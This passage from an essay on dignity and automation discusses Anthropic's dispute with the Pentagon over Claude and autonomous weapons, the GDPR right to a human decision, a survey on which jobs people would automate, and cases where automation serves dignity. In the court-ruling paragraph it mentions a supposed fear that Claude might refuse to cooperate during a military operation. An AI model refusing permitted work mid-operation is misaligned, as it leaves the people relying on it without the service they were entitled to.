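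### Why Anthropic said no

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons, at the risk of losing a large customer. This looks like the kind of ethical refusal that Markoff thought would be remarkable, but whether it was one depends on the reason Anthropic gave.

The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and its chief executive defended them on different grounds in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He rejected mass surveillance on principle, calling it "incompatible with democratic values". He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that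 today's AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He added that the weapons would need oversight and guardrails that don't yet exist, and that Anthropic had offered to help the department make the systems more reliable.

The stated reason for refusing the weapons was therefore reliability. Amodei mentioned the risk to American troops and civilians, but not the dignity of the people such weapons would target, and a reliable enough weapon would remove his objection. He may have had other reasons too, and chosen this one because generals could accept it in a negotiation, but there is no public evidence that he did.

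By Rudner's argument, a refusal based on reliability still contains a value judgement about how reliable is reliable enough. In this case the two sides didn't openly disagree even about that threshold. ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says* reports that the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied that the department wanted autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The department objected to a supplier setting the limits. The undersecretary Emil Michael accuses Amodei of wanting to control the military personally in Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026).

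In March the department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which shut it out of defence contracts. Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, soon temporarily blocked the label. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* quotes her as writing that if the Pentagon had real security concerns, it "could just stop using Claude". In August, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*, she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company.

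In a separate case, an appeals court in Washington, D.C., then ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the department had relied on two laws. The one in the California case required the company to have a bad motive. On the majority's reading, the other required only a reasonable fear, such as that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But they held that the test was what the company does, so under that law it made no difference whether Anthropic had acted on principle. The company has asked the full court to rehear the case, which the government opposed on 18 November, according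 to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

### A right to a human decision

Many people have applied for a loan or a job and had software turn them down. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side, and contest the decision.

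The article doesn't mention dignity. But it applies to correct decisions as well as mistaken ones, so it seems to protect something besides accuracy.

The rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank could escape it by having a clerk approve whatever the computer recommends. This is the kind of empty review that Green criticised. The EU's Court of Justice closed part of this loophole in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score.

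The case for a human decision begins with the personal circumstances that a score leaves out. Suppose the software refuses Anna because 12 per cent of borrowers with a record like hers fail to repay, against 4 per cent of borrowers in general. That refusal is based on what other people did. A loan officer could ask why she missed three payments, learn that she was in hospital, and decide that her record is a poor guide to whether she will repay. Even if he still refused, he would have listened to her reasons and would have to explain his own.

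But loan officers also generalise about groups, often ones they shouldn't. An officer with four minutes for each file may treat the applicant as a data point more than any program would. And if the software is more accurate, leaving the decision to people harms some applicants. Suppose the software wrongly refuses 5 in every 100 creditworthy applicants and officers wrongly refuse 8. If officers decided 10,000 such cases, 300 more people would go without loans they deserved. They might well feel that these refusals, rather than the use of software, were the failure of respect.

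Having a human decide only when someone asks for it avoids most of that harm. Anna can weigh the officer's higher error rate against the chance to explain herself, and she bears the risk if she chooses him. Britain has moved towards this arrangement with a 2025 law that lets organisations automate most significant decisions as long as people can contest them and get a human to step in.

A right that someone can waive by ticking a box is more like a claim on another person's attention than like dignity in Kant's sense, which nobody can give up. Such a claim seems the better thing to protect in lending, where applicants differ in whether they want a person's attention. A right that can be waived doesn't help with weapons, because nobody asks the target for consent.

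### Jobs people want to keep human

If people value human decisions for their own sake, some of their resistance to AI should persist however good it gets. Simon Friis and James Riley looked for such resistance in a 2025 survey of 2,357 American adults, described in Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. The survey covered 940 occupations, and each person rated a sample of them twice, first with AI as it was at the time and then imagining AI that did the job better than people and at lower cost.

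The public supported automating 30 per cent of the occupations (about 282) on the first rating and 58 per cent (about 545) on the second. Only the AI's supposed performance and cost changed between the ratings, so the increase measures how much of the resistance was about performance.

About 395 occupations still lacked support, but not all of the remaining opposition was a matter of principle. A respondent might oppose replacing cashiers because she worries about their wages. Friis and Riley therefore added a scale of moral repugnance, which measures whether people think using AI in a job is inherently wrong, whatever the benefits. On this scale, respondents considered a small group of occupations, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists, off limits however well AI performed. The Berkman Klein Center's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* summarises the research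 as showing that resistance comes from doubts about feasibility, not from ethics. That is fair for most jobs, but it leaves out the few that people object to on moral grounds, which are the ones relevant to dignity.

Weizenbaum would have approved of including therapists on the list. But people may object to a practice in a survey and still take part in it. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.* reports that OpenAI's head of safety described an emotional, personal conversation with ChatGPT soon after the company gave it a voice.

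For these jobs in particular, the two ratings may also fail to separate objections to a machine's performance from objections in principle to its use. A respondent told to imagine a machine that hears confession better than a priest may think the instruction makes no sense, because a confession is by definition heard by a human. She would then reject the machine on both ratings, and it would be hard to tell which objection she had. McCarthy and Weizenbaum had the same problem with the word "cure".

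Even a perfect survey couldn't prove that automating these jobs is wrong. In 1958 only 4 per cent of Americans told Gallup that they approved of marriages between black and white people. That result showed a great deal about American attitudes, but it was no evidence that such marriages were wrong. Wide acceptance of automation wouldn't prove that it is right either, since most of the people who would let software decide benefit claims will never make a claim themselves.

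Survey answers are still evidence of what people would mind, which a designer needs to know to estimate *d*. In HBS Working Knowledge's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs*, Riley advises companies to find out where the public most values a personal touch before they deploy AI. The advice is sensible, though a company could follow it purely to keep its customers.

### When the job is the indignity

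Dignity can also be a reason to automate. Wiener argued in *The Human Use of Human Beings* that chaining a man to an oar as a source of power degrades him, and that giving him a repetitive factory job that needs hardly any of his brain degrades him almost as much.

In India, men still climb into sewers to clear them by hand, although the law restricts the practice. Most come from the lowest castes, and some suffocate. Giving them better shovels would be augmentation, but sending a robot down instead would show them more respect. The men would also lose their wages, though, and a city that left them with nothing could hardly claim to have acted for their dignity.

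Outsiders can be wrong about which jobs are degrading. A hospital cleaner may be proud of work that a software engineer would find humiliating, and Shao and colleagues found that the workers they surveyed differed widely over which tasks they wanted to hand over to AI. When a job is dangerous, people can sometimes avoid the danger and still make the decisions. A bomb disposal officer can stay behind a wall and operate a robot by remote control while still choosing which wire to cut.

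Dignity also matters to the people receiving care. An old man who can no longer wash himself may prefer a machine to a stranger, because a machine can't look at him with pity or disgust. Heyns objected to autonomous weapons because they cannot see a person as a person, but this man may be relieved that the machine can't. The man in the next room may find the machine cold and want a nurse who talks to him. A care home that made the same arrangement for both men would fail one of them, even if the machine washed people well.
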